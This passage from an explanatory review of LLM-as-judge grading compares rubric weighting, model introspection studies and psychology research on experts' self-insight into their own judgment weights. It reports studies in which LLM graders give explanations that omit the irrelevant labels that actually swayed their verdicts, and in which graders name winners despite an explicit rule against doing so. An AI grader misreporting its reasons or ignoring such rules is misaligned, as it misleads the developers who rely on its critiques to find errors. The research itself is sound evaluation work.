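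The comparison also favored the rubric, because the researchers used the labels to choose its items. An expert who names cues from memory might choose worse ones. A drawback of refitting is that it needs labels. With 32 labels per dataset, about as many examples as Husain starts with, two of the four graders did slightly worse than with no adaptation. With 256 labels, all four improved, by 1.67 to 4.06 percentage points.

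Some graders also seem to have a default verdict for a rubric item before they read the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, did all the grading, and a separate classifier given only the text of each rubric item predicted the model's verdicts better than chance. This could be because some items are easier to satisfy than others. But the researchers also gave the grader pairs of answers to the same question, one written to satisfy an item and one written to violate it, and its verdict changed as it should have in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the answers may have been faulty, and stronger graders would probably do better, but a grader like this one would be a poor substitute for the expert who wrote the items.

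### When a rubric fixes no winner

A rubric can fail to determine which answer is better even when everyone agrees on every cue. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* with two answers to someone who asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and mentions the cost. Answer B briefly recommends one option. Each answer meets two of the four rubric items.

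| Rubric item | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | .35 | .15 |
| Mentions travel cost | 1 | 0 | .35 | .15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | .15 | .35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | .15 | .35 |
| **Total, A to B** | | | **.70 to .30** | **.30 to .70** |

The rubric lists items without weights, so it permits both weightings, and they give opposite winners. Pan and colleagues consider a verdict supported only if every permitted weighting favours the same answer. Let x_i be A's score minus B's score on item i, and let w_i be that item's weight. The rubric supports A if the smallest possible value of Σ w_i x_i is above zero, and B if the largest is below zero. Here the sum ranges from −.40 to +.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

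A grader that picks A anyway has added a premise, for example that options and prices matter more than brevity. Pan and colleagues use the term "silent value completion" for picking a winner without declaring the premise the choice needs. The term refers only to the unsupported verdict, not to what happened inside the model.

TradeoffBench measures how often this happens, using simple tasks such as addition and unit conversion. Software writes the answers, so the correct score is known on each of five items: correctness, completeness, format, brevity and the use of a required word. In the strictest test, the graders saw only which answer was better on each item, not the answers themselves. They were to name a winner only if one answer was better on at least one item and worse on none. If each answer was better on something, they were to report that the rubric did not determine a winner. The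 instructions explicitly ruled out invented weights and majority votes.

Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly handled all 2,855 cases that had no conflict. But in the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner anyway, from 9% of the time for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B.

Many of these verdicts reflected the order of the answers more than any priority. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B chose the same answer both times on 176 conflicts and the same position both times on 766. Across all six models, 577 choices stayed the same after the swap, and all of them favoured the answer that won on more items, which was in effect the majority vote that the instruction prohibited.

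Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the scores were exact. Three models with reasoning enabled broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. They also got every case without a conflict right, so they weren't just refusing to decide.

Because graders normally have to read the answers themselves, Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol the full text of 200 conflicting pairs, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions left the trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of 400 cases, although its own item scores showed a conflict every time. In 119 of the 400 cases (29.8%), it named a winner without stating a premise that would justify the choice. The required output format changed along with the instructions, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference.

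The explicit rule worked less well on ordinary chatbot responses. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of responses from MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons. For each pair, four people had all read the cues the same way and found a conflict. Despite the rule, GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 16 of 45 usable judgments, and three open models did so in 25 of 46, 35 of 46 and 25 of 29. Each of these verdicts followed correctly from the grader's own item scores, but the graders had read the cues differently from the four people, and their scores showed no conflict.

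### Other people's cue readings

Pan and colleagues then measured, without using a language model, how much cue reading matters. In MultiPref, four people compare each pair of responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and each also gives an overall verdict. They applied their rule to one rater's three readings and checked the result against that rater's overall verdict. Next they replaced those readings with the average of the other three raters' readings and checked the result against the same verdict.

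The rule gave the wrong winner in 16 of 2,707 comparisons (0.6%) with the rater's own readings and in 780 (28.8%) with the peers' averages. Averaging did not cause the increase, because using a single peer's readings produced a similar one.

Wrong weights cannot explain these errors either. The rule picks a winner only when one response is better on some items and worse on none, so any positive weights would produce the same winner. A grader with the right weights for an expert could therefore still fail to reproduce many of the expert's verdicts if it read the cues differently from the expert.

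The 0.6% may overstate how well raters' own readings predict their verdicts, because a rater who already prefers one response overall may mark it as more helpful and more truthful to match. These raters also weren't necessarily experts with shared training, who might read cues more alike. But the increase is large enough that it is hard to assume a grader will read cues reliably.

The high agreement in *JudgeProfile* is consistent with this result because it covers many narrow attributes, such as which response is more specific, and only comparisons that the graders found clear. Helpfulness and truthfulness are broad, and the graders in *JudgeProfile* also often disagreed about factual accuracy. A developer might get more consistent cue readings by asking about narrower attributes, but would then have more weights to set.

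LLM graders can apply even a narrow criterion differently from people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM graders' ratings of a response's wordiness correlated at .87 with its length, while people's ratings correlated at .44. People seem to have judged wordiness partly by something else, perhaps by whether the length served a purpose. If an expert asks an LLM grader to penalise wordiness, it may penalise length instead.

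Agreement on the verdict can hide such differences. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) used three models to judge whether chatbots' medical answers left out anything important. When a model and a clinician both judged an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in only 24.6% of cases. In one disagreement, the clinician wanted advice to avoid weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the model flagged a lack of warnings about conditions such as preeclampsia.

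More detailed rubrics made the models flag more answers as incomplete but did not help them flag the right ones. On 540 answers that clinicians had annotated, the models ranked a randomly chosen complete answer above an incomplete one 49% to 56% of the time, depending on the model and rubric, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the false alarms concerned omissions that the clinicians considered unimportant. Even with a longer rubric, the models applied a different standard of completeness from the clinicians.

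### Whether a grader can report its own weights

If a grader could accurately describe its priorities, an expert could read the description and correct it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues tested whether language models can describe their priorities accurately in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. Each character had five randomly generated weights, one per attribute. The models never saw the weights, only 50 example choices per character.

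The training worked. Weights estimated by regression from the models' later choices correlated .84 and .87 with the intended weights. Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute, and the answers correlated .54 and .50 with the weights estimated from their choices. Answers from versions of the models without this training correlated .10 and −.01 with those same weights, so common sense about condos does not explain the result.

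Plunkett and colleagues next trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters. Reports about the other half improved to .74 and .75. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had not been taught, with correlations rising from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. For comparison, the family doctors' stated and captured weights correlated at .66 to .69 on average, although the tasks and calculations differed.

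*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may have been recalling a description of their preferences, learned along with the preferences themselves, rather than observing how they made a decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept that possibility. It matters for graders because a new rubric may change how much weight a model gives each criterion, and the description it recalls might not change to match.

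A model can also learn to apply weights long before it can report them accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open Qwen3 models. Early in training, the weights behind the largest model's choices correlated .82 with the intended weights, but the weights it reported correlated only about .25 with those behind its choices. Later, these correlations were .92 and .83. The smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and two ended up with reports that correlated negatively with their choices.

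Atkinson and colleagues also found a way to tell, without reading the reports, which models report accurately. They measured which parts of a model's added training affected its choices and which affected its reports. The two patterns overlapped more in models that reported accurately, with an average similarity of .34 compared with .08 in the others. The method requires access to the model's internals, and so far they have tested it only on artificial preferences like Macbeth's.

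### Reasons written to fit the verdict

LLM graders usually explain a verdict in a few sentences, which are much less precise than a list of weights. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether these explanations mention what influenced the verdict. They attached irrelevant labels to pairs of responses, for example marking one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, and then swapped the labels. A grader that judged only the content would have made the same choice both times.

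Swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing, but neither model's explanations for these choices mentioned the dates. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also left out what had really influenced them. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its explanations on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. These are older models, and the test used only 100 pairs per dataset.

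Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this tendency "rationalization bias". They gave five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content in different words, and varied the labels that attributed the summaries to an LLM or to older software. The graders rewrote much of their explanation when the label changed, even if their verdict stayed the same. Some rewording is natural whenever a prompt changes, but two of the five models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, often changed their arguments to suit the label, which is stronger evidence of the bias.

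Tapwal and colleagues also tested whether listing standards for the graders would help. One prompt told them to consider accuracy, completeness, brevity and fluency before deciding. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, the graders were more likely to favour it under this prompt than under one that listed no standards. The list may have given them more criteria on which to credit the extra length.

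A third prompt worked better. It required the grader to write notes on each standard with supporting quotations, score the summaries from those notes alone without changing the notes, and then give a verdict. Graders that had seen false labels changed their verdict in 5% to 22% of cases when they were shown the true ones, compared with 75% to 85% under the other two prompts. Part of the improvement probably came from the grader calling two equivalent summaries a tie more often. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and reported no margins of error.

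These results are a problem for developers who find a grader's mistakes by reading its critiques, as Carter and Husain did at Honeycomb. An expert can correct bad reasons that appear in a critique but will miss any influence that doesn't. Varying one cue while keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the verdict changes, is a more reliable check.

### Explicit rules and separate totals

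Defenders of rubrics can reply that these failures come from asking one model to read the cues, weigh them and pick a winner in a single step. A developer can instead have the model score each item, then write down how the items trade off and have ordinary software compute the total. Pan and colleagues recommend this arrangement. Software that applies a written rule cannot add premises to it, and it can flag cases the rule leaves undecided.

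This works well when the experts themselves add up points. Rao and Callison-Burch used regression to recover the value of each rubric item from teaching assistants' marks on four chemistry questions. On three of the questions, the items explained at least 98.5% of the variance in the marks, so a computed total would have reproduced nearly all of it. On the fourth, they explained 54.2%, partly because the assistants had given 13 answers full marks without marking any rubric item.

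Most expert judgment has no official point values, so someone has to decide how much weight each criterion gets. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) describes having experts set the weights as costly and hard to scale, and mentions methods that infer them from pairwise comparisons instead. If a language model makes those comparisons, the weights will still reflect the model's priorities.

An expert who can't give exact weights may still be able to give a range for each one. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four qualities and chose an overall winner. They let each quality count for anything from 20% to 40% of the total. If three qualities favour one model and the fourth favours the other, the first model wins by at least .60 to .40. If two favour one model, one favours the other and one is tied, the first model's worst case is .40 to .40,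 so the rule leaves the comparison undecided.

With these limits, the rule decided 80.5% of 30,425 comparisons, up from 78.0% when the winner could not be worse on any quality. The rule's choice differed from people's overall choice in 3.9% of the newly decided comparisons, compared with 0.9% of the others. Pan and colleagues also tested limits under which safety could count for up to 55%. The rule then no longer picked the less safe option when the other three qualities favored it, and left 238 such cases undecided. Whether to pick the less safe option in these cases is a value judgment, but the limits at least put it in writing, so an expert can dispute it.

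An expert's own verdicts can also limit the possible weightings. For each of 80 MultiPref raters, Pan and colleagues took up to four earlier comparisons in which the items conflicted and kept only the weightings that matched the rater's choices. For two raters, no weighting matched. For the others, the narrower limits settled 110 more comparisons. The rater had a clear preference in 106 of these, and the rule got 16 (15.1%) wrong, even though it used the raters' own cue readings. The small number of earlier verdicts may explain some of these errors, but the raters may also not have been following a fixed weighted sum.

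A computed total works poorly for an expert whose priorities depend on the case, such as one who ignores style in a medical answer but values it in a speech. *JudgeProfile* offers some evidence that such patterns matter. With all the training labels, three of the four graders predicted the reference labels better after fine-tuning through a small set of added parameters than with new weights. Cao and colleagues suggest that one set of weights per dataset may be too rigid.

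The language model also still has to read the cues, and a single misreading can change which answer wins. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a grader comparing two answers to someone anxious about an interview. The grader wrongly credited the curt answer with an empathetic tone, and with five equally weighted items, that answer won by four points to three. To address this, they ask about each item in six different wordings and give less weight to items on which the grader's answers vary, which improved agreement with human preferences on five benchmarks. But this method lowers the weight of tone because the model reads tone unreliably, even if tone is what the expert cares about most.

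## How accurately experts can report their weights

The family doctors' stated weights differed from the weights captured from their judgments. Researchers who think experts misdescribe their judgment attribute this gap to the doctors' limited self-insight, while defenders of written reasons attribute it to the questions the doctors had to answer. Some of the gap would appear even if every doctor had perfect self-insight, because both sets of weights are estimates, and errors in either set lower the correlation between them.

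Suppose an expert knows her weights exactly, but weights captured from two sets of her judgments would correlate only .80, and two sets of her stated weights would correlate only .70. If the errors are random, her stated and captured weights will correlate about √(.80 × .70), or .75. These reliabilities are invented, and researchers rarely know how reliable an expert's stated weights are. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), a critical review of evidence that people decide without knowing how, notes that experts usually state their weights just once, after a long series of judgments.

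### How a correct report can look wrong

A hypothetical expert grades answers by accuracy and clarity. Each step up in accuracy adds two points to the grade she gives, and each step up in clarity adds one. She reports these weights correctly. Her grades also include random variation with a standard deviation of two points. The table gives the standardised weights that a regression on 50 answers would typically produce. In the first row, accuracy and clarity each have a standard deviation of one step and are uncorrelated. Each later row changes one condition.

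| Condition | Weight for accuracy | Weight for clarity | Standard error of each weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | .67 | .33 | .10 |
| Accuracy varies half as much | .41 | .41 | .12 |
| Random variation doubles | .44 | .22 | .13 |
| The two cues correlate .80 | .57 | .29 | .14 |

When the answers differ less in accuracy, accuracy and clarity look equally important, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the expert overrates accuracy. Comparing points per step would avoid this mistake, because those stay at two for accuracy and one for clarity. Doubling the random variation shrinks both weights but keeps their ratio the same, and the weight for clarity would then not be statistically significant in about six out of ten samples.

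Correlated cues mainly make the weights less certain. The standard error of cue i's weight is

√[(1 − R_s²) / ((1 − R_i²) × (m − k − 1))]

where m is the number of cases, k is the number of cues, and R_i² is the share of cue i's variance that the other cues predict. In the last row R_i² is .64, so about 95% of samples would put clarity's weight somewhere between .01 and .56. Samples that overstate clarity also tend to understate accuracy.

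Experimenters often avoid this by constructing cases with uncorrelated cues, but that can create a new mismatch. Newell and Shanks repeat an example from Harries, Evans and Dennis, in which a doctor uses either excess body weight or blood pressure to decide about hypertension because the two often occur together in real patients. If they are unrelated in the artificial patients, the doctor may keep switching between them. The regression will then give each a moderate weight, although the doctor will truthfully call both very important.

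Experts may also interpret "important" as how well a cue predicts the outcome, when the researcher wants to know how much it affected their judgments. A doctor who rates family history 9 out of 10 may be right that it predicts heart disease, even if it has little effect on what she prescribes. Other experts may call a cue important because it decides their judgment on the rare occasions when it varies. An examiner who would fail any answer that recommends a fatal dose can reasonably call safety the most important quality, yet safety will get no weight in a regression on 50 harmless answers.

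### Counting cues

Other studies, like the prescribing studies, counted a cue as used only if its weight was statistically significant. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) shows how much such counts depend on the researcher's choices. In a 1981 study, 26 psychiatrists decided whether to prescribe the drug haloperidol based on eight symptoms. They were counted as using an average of 2.4 symptoms if the researcher accepted a 5% risk of a false positive, 1.9 at 1%, and 1.0 at 0.1%.

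The number of cases matters just as much. In a 1978 study, seven livestock experts rated the breeding quality of pigs. They appeared to use an average of 10.1 of 11 cues in 128 judgments of written descriptions, but only 0.9 in 16 judgments of photographs. Beckstead recalculated the size of each cue's effect and found that 35 of the 77 effects were larger with the photographs. Small samples tend to inflate such figures, so the cues may not have mattered more in the photographs. But the experiment gives little reason to think the experts relied on a single cue when they judged them.

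This kind of test can miss cues that were used. *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (Rakow, 2014) describes a formula that used seven cues to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When Rakow analysed the formula's predictions in the way he had analysed people's, only five cues came out as significant. By the usual reasoning, a person who made the same predictions and correctly reported using seven cues would be judged to have overestimated the number.

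The gap between the ten cues the family doctors said they used and the four the regressions detected is therefore weak evidence of poor self-insight. A better test is how well the stated weights predict the doctors' decisions, because it uses no significance threshold and random variation in the decisions limits how well either stated or captured weights can predict them. On the cholesterol task, the doctors' stated weights explained roughly three-fifths of what a weighted sum could explain, and the shortfall is too large to dismiss as noise in the regression.

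### Recognising one's own policy

The psychologists Reilly and Doherty suspected that people know more about their policies than they can express in points. In studies published in 1989 and 1992, they captured students' policies and later asked each student to pick out their own from among several others. In the first study, the students judged 160 cases with 19 cues, and seven of 11 picked their own, which Reilly and Doherty called an "astonishing degree of insight". In the second, the students judged 100 cases with six or 12 cues, and 35 of 77 picked their own.

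Conventional measures in the same two studies showed the usual poor to moderate self-insight. Reilly and Doherty held some judgments back from the regressions, and the captured weights predicted these better than the stated weights did for almost every student. The stated and captured weights agreed more closely when the cases kept the natural correlations between cues, as the example of the doctor and the two symptoms would suggest.

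Beckstead objects that the display made recognition easier. Reilly and Doherty showed each policy as a set of numbers adding up to 100 and replaced every non-significant weight with a zero. Most students said they had looked for the zeros. But whether a weak cue became a zero depended partly on how consistent the student had been. With 19 cues and 160 cases, a cue had to explain an extra 0.8% of the variance to keep its weight if the regression fitted very well, and 3.9% if it fitted moderately. Still, the zeros could help only students who had some idea which cues had hardly affected them.

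In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, doctors tried to pick out their own policies about ten months after judging their patients. Each saw 12 bar charts and chose the three that looked most like their policy. Their captured policy was among the three 48% of the time and their stated policy 50% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If some doctors knew their captured policy and the rest guessed, about three in ten knew it. Darker bars marked the significant cues here too, so some doctors may have looked for the pattern of dark bars.

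Recognizing one's own policy is much easier than describing it. A doctor who remembers only that she ignored age can rule out most of the charts and may find her own, even if she can't say whether diabetes counted for twice as much as smoking. A developer writing a prompt needs to know those relative weights. Researchers must also collect enough decisions to capture the policies before they can prepare the charts, so recognition can help check a captured policy but can't replace one.

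Interviews may get closer to a usable description. Newell and Shanks report a study in which Ikomi and Guion (2000) used structured interviews to ask flight instructors how they made their judgments. For 12 of the 19 instructors, the policy they described predicted their judgments better than the weights captured by regression did. If the two methods were equally good, interviews would do at least this well about 18% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that interviews beat regression. But the instructors' results differed greatly from the students', and the instructors were experts in the subject they were judging.

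### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the standard account of when to trust what people say about their thinking in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can accurately report thoughts while attending to them. Saying these thoughts aloud may slow people's thinking but should not change its course much. Asking people to explain their thoughts is different, because explaining takes extra thought. People who are asked later, or asked about something they never attended to, may infer a plausible answer instead of remembering one. They may also be unable to report steps that practice has made automatic.

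An expert who thinks aloud while reading a research proposal might remark that the sample is tiny, that someone has already done the main experiment, and that the budget looks sensible. These remarks are good evidence of what she noticed and in what order, but they don't show how much the tiny sample lowered her score unless she weighs it against something else aloud. Someone also has to turn the remarks into a scoring rule. Rolison (2009), in *Implicit and Explicit Processes in Multiple Cue Judgement*, cites a 1979 study in which regressions predicted physicians' judgments better than models built from the physicians' think-aloud records, and warns that researchers can misinterpret such records.

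When developers collect critiques for LLM graders, the expert writes each one after reaching a verdict. She is justifying that verdict to a reader, which encourages reasons that sound respectable. However, she is writing about a single case that is still in front of her. Newell and Shanks say people should report immediately, with the same material in view as when they decided. A critique meets both conditions far better than a set of ratings given after 130 patients. Newell and Shanks also want reports to be free of influences such as the wish to look good, and a critique written for colleagues meets that condition less well than private remarks do.

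A developer can therefore trust the observations in a critique ("the query covers only one hour") more than the expert's account of what decided the verdict. Developers could roughly check these accounts by recording a few experts thinking aloud as they read, then comparing the recordings with their critiques. A reason that appears only in the critique may be an afterthought, or the expert may have noticed it while reading without saying so.

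Newell and Shanks add that the researcher must ask about the right thing. Their example is Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who cited the stockings' quality and never mentioned position. Suppose the shoppers worked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. They would end up with the rightmost pair, and "quality" would be an honest description of their rule. Position would have affected only the order in which they compared the pairs. An expert's stated reason can also be correct even when a feature she never mentions, such as which answer she read last, helps predict her verdict.

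### People who have just learned a task

Nobody can observe how a senior doctor learned to weigh symptoms, so some researchers teach volunteers a new task and question them about it. Jonathan Evans, who had led the first cholesterol study, did this with colleagues in 2003. Participants used imaginary job candidates' scores on several tests, only some of them relevant, to predict how suitable each candidate was. After 80 to 100 predictions with feedback and 40 without, they rated each test's relevance from 1 to 7. In the second experiment, changing the number of tests, or whether a high score counted for or against a candidate, strongly affected people's predictions but not how well their ratings separated relevant from irrelevant tests. The ratings separated them reliably in only one of three versions of the task. Evans and colleagues concluded that people had learned the task largely without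 being able to put their knowledge into words.

Newell and Shanks think the participants may have been confused or forgetful. Participants gave their ratings only after the 40 predictions without feedback, and each session included three different tasks, all with tests labeled A to F. The ratings also measured knowledge of the task, namely which tests were relevant to the job. People can know this without knowing their own weights, or the reverse.

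In *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006), Lagnado and colleagues had participants learn to predict an outcome from four cues and rate, at every prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. They compared these ratings with weights from a "rolling" regression, refitted to a moving window of recent predictions to track changes as people learned. The ratings correlated strongly and positively with the weights, and participants distinguished strong cues from weak ones fairly early on. In *Learning in a changing environment* (2010), Speekenbrink and Shanks changed how well the cues predicted the outcome partway through the task. Participants adapted, and their reports of how they had adapted matched their predictions.

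Rating every cue at every step might turn an intuitive judgment into a deliberate one, which would be easier to describe. Lagnado and colleagues checked that the ratings did not change how accurately people predicted, but people could have switched to a different way of thinking that was equally accurate. The participants were also novices with a handful of cues and an hour or so of practice. The results are evidence against the idea that people can never observe their own weighting, but they are weaker evidence about a specialist whose weighting has become automatic over 20 years.

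### Choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence for self-insight comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited online samples of Americans that matched the population for age, race and gender. Each person made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films, each described in a table of nine attributes. Afterwards, people reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

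Morris and colleagues tested whether people chose by adding up weighted attributes or by a simpler method, such as relying on one decisive attribute or giving equal weight to every attribute that matters. They found that only 40% of people had used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies that fitted a weighted sum to everyone may therefore have counted some accurate reports as mistakes.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
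|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| The same, each person's top three attributes only | .71 | .80 | .42 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These correlations surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, who predicted a correlation of .44 on average, and none predicted more than .80. The specialists were right about the last row, though, predicting 36% on average. Guessing at random would give about 17%.

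People might have inferred their weights from their own choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' reports correlated about .63 with the fitted weights for homes and .32 for films, well below the choosers' own reports. The choosers evidently knew something that observers did not learn from the choices, but it could have been long-standing knowledge of their own tastes rather than awareness of the decision as it happened.

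None of these tasks involved expert judgment. They had no right answer and no professional standard to meet, and the tables listed every attribute. Morris and colleagues had also told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The film task is closer to grading because its attributes included the quality of the plot and the dialogue. Its .57 is below the family doctors' .66 to .69 and only slightly above what Plunkett and colleagues found for language models before training them to report their weights.

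A student thesis by Farber (2026) seems to contradict Morris and colleagues. In it, 471 people chose between foods with nine attributes and said which attribute was most important to them. Only 12.9% named the attribute that their choices suggested, when guessing would give about 11%. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed about 100 to measure one person's weights. Many of the mismatches could therefore be errors in estimating the weights people used.

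### Which reports hold up

Experts' reports become less dependable as they become more specific, and the way of asking matters at every level.

| What the expert reports | How well it holds up | Most promising way to ask |
|---|---|---|
| This cue made no difference | Well | Go through a full list of cues |
| This cue counts for or against | Usually | Compare two cases that differ only in that cue |
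| These few cues matter most | Fairly well | Ask during the cases or straight after |
| This is the order of the cues | Moderately | Ask about influence on the verdicts, not importance |
| These are the exact weights | Poorly for doctors, better in simple choices | Interview the expert, then test the weights on new cases |
| This cue matters only when that one is high | Unclear | Describe possible rules and let the expert choose |

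The doctors who got the direction of smoking's effect wrong had answered a general question about it. Morris and colleagues also began with a general question, asking which level of each attribute people liked most and least, and participants found it confusing. In later studies, the researchers asked people to choose between two options that differed in only one attribute. An expert can answer that kind of question by making a judgment, without needing a theory of how they judge.

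Experts' reports of their most important cue deserve some caution. Rolison cites work by Brehmer and Brehmer in which people sometimes named the wrong cue even when asked only for the most important one. The doctors did better as a group, rating cholesterol highest. Their rankings matched their captured weights only moderately, so a developer who takes an expert's ranking literally will often put two neighbouring cues in the wrong order.

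The evidence is thinnest on how accurately experts report rules and interactions. Morris and colleagues asked about three simplifying rules but fitted no interactions between attributes. Rakow gave mental health practitioners descriptions of several ways to judge, some resembling a balance sheet and others a troubleshooting guide, and many chose descriptions in which one finding determines what to look at next. If he had asked them to divide 100 points among the cues, they would have had to misdescribe how they judge. A written prompt can include such a rule, but the developer still has to test whether it predicts the expert's verdicts better than a plain sum. Psychologist D's careful account of his patterns did not predict his verdicts better than a plain sum did.

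## When wrong weights change the verdict

A grader built on badly misreported weights can still rank cases almost as the expert would. Suppose an expert's captured weights for four equally variable cues are .6, .3, .1 and 0, but she says that all four count equally, so the developer gives each a weight of .25. The totals from the two sets of weights correlate .74 if the cues are uncorrelated across the cases, and .93 if every pair of cues correlates .5.

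Let w and v be two sets of weights that each add up to 1, and let ρ be the correlation between every pair of cues. The totals then correlate

r = [(1 − ρ)Σw_i v_i + ρ] / √([(1 − ρ)Σw_i² + ρ] × [(1 − ρ)Σv_i² + ρ])

In the example, Σw_i v_i is .25, Σw_i² is .46 and Σv_i² is .25. As ρ approaches 1, the weights drop out of the formula and r approaches 1. An answer that is strong on one cue is then usually strong on the others, so it gets a high total whichever cue counts most. Decision researchers call this the flat maximum because a graph of accuracy against the weights has a broad, flat top.

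Even when the totals from the two sets of weights correlate at .93, they rank about one pair of answers in eight in opposite orders, assuming the totals are normally distributed. At a correlation of .74, this rises to nearly one pair in four.

### Crude weights and outcomes

The best-known evidence for the flat maximum began as a check on judgmental bootstrapping. In his study of graduate admissions, Dawes had credited the method's success to the experts' valid principles. He withdrew that claim in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), writing "I was wrong". He had asked an assistant to draw 10,000 sets of weights for each task, with the correct signs but random sizes. On three of the five tasks he eventually reported, the random weights predicted better on average than models of the judges.

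Dawes and Corrigan published the results in 1974, after a leading journal had rejected them as premature. Hogarth adds that distinguished members of a conference audience told Dawes the results were impossible. The first five rows of the table come from that work, as reported in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. The last three come from *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020), which repeated the test on hiring decisions. All the figures are correlations with the outcome.

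| What people predicted | People | Random weights, average | Equal weights | Best weights for these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | .28 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Graduate grades (Illinois students predicting) | .33 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| The same grades (Oregon students predicting) | .37 | .51 | .60 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | .19 | .39 | .48 | .54 |
| Values assigned to drawn figures | .84 | .84 | .97 | .97 |
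| Managers' performance, Company A | .17 | .18 | .19 | .25 |
| Managers' performance, Company B, 1980s | .16 | .34 | .33 | .40 |
| Managers' performance, Company B, 1990s | .13 | .24 | .22 | .30 |

The last column overstates how well regression predicts, because it tests the weights on the same cases used to estimate them. On new cases, regression scored .57 for the graduate grades and .38 for the faculty ratings, below equal weights both times. Dawes's rule of thumb was that estimated weights need 15 to 20 cases per cue before they do better than equal weights.

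In the hiring study, psychologists with doctorates assessed 847 candidates for management jobs. They combined ratings of seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, into an overall rating, and supervisors later rated the candidates' work. Random weights predicted the supervisors' ratings better than the experts did in 77% of 10,000 draws at Company A and in every draw for both samples from Company B. Yu and Kuncel also drew new random weights for each candidate, which lowered the average correlations to .09, .16 and .12. At Company B, the experts predicted little better than these changing weights did.

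Yu and Kuncel conclude that applying weights consistently matters more than which weights are used. They pooled the ratings of 23 to 30 assessors in each sample, so the inconsistency includes differences between assessors as well as variation in how each assessor applied their own weights. The test also favoured crude weights, because every weight was positive and employers want all the rated qualities.

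Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gave a mathematical reason for such results. If k uncorrelated cues have best standardised coefficients spread evenly between .25 and .75, replacing every coefficient with .5 produces an expected loss of k/48 of the outcome's variance, or about 4% with two cues and 6% with three. (Wainer printed k/96, but his calculation leaves out a factor of two.) For graders, his conditions matter more than the exact figure. He told readers to point every cue in the right direction, discard cues with very small coefficients, and make sure the remaining cues correlate positively. A developer who gives equal points to all ten cues that a family doctor claims to use may include several with coefficients small enough that Wainer would discard them.

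These studies measure accuracy on outcomes, so they are less reassuring for a developer who wants to reproduce the expert's own verdicts. Suppose a weighted sum fits the four-cue expert's judgments with an R_s of .80. A grader using her captured weights would then correlate .80 with her judgments. A grader using equal weights would correlate .74 with them if the cues correlate .5 with each other, and .59 if the cues are uncorrelated.

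### Where the protection fails

The next table shows the correlation between the expert's totals and the grader's, with the captured weights still at .6, .3, .1 and 0. In the last column, every pair of cues correlates at −.3, which is close to the lowest value possible when all pairs among four cues have the same correlation.

| The grader's weights | Cues correlate .5 | Cues uncorrelated | Cues correlate −.3 |
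|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order: .4, .3, .2, .1 | .98 | .94 | .95 |
| Equal: .25 each | .93 | .74 | .29 |
| Equal, but the second cue counts the wrong way | .70 | .29 | −.07 |
| Equal, but the first cue is missing | .81 | .34 | −.64 |

When cues favour different answers, the weights determine which one wins. Suppose answer A is one step better than answer B on the first cue, and B is one step better on each of the other three. The captured weights favour A by .6 to .4, but the stated weights favour B by .75 to .25. The expert and the grader have read every cue identically, and her weights do determine a winner, unlike a rubric that lists items without weights.

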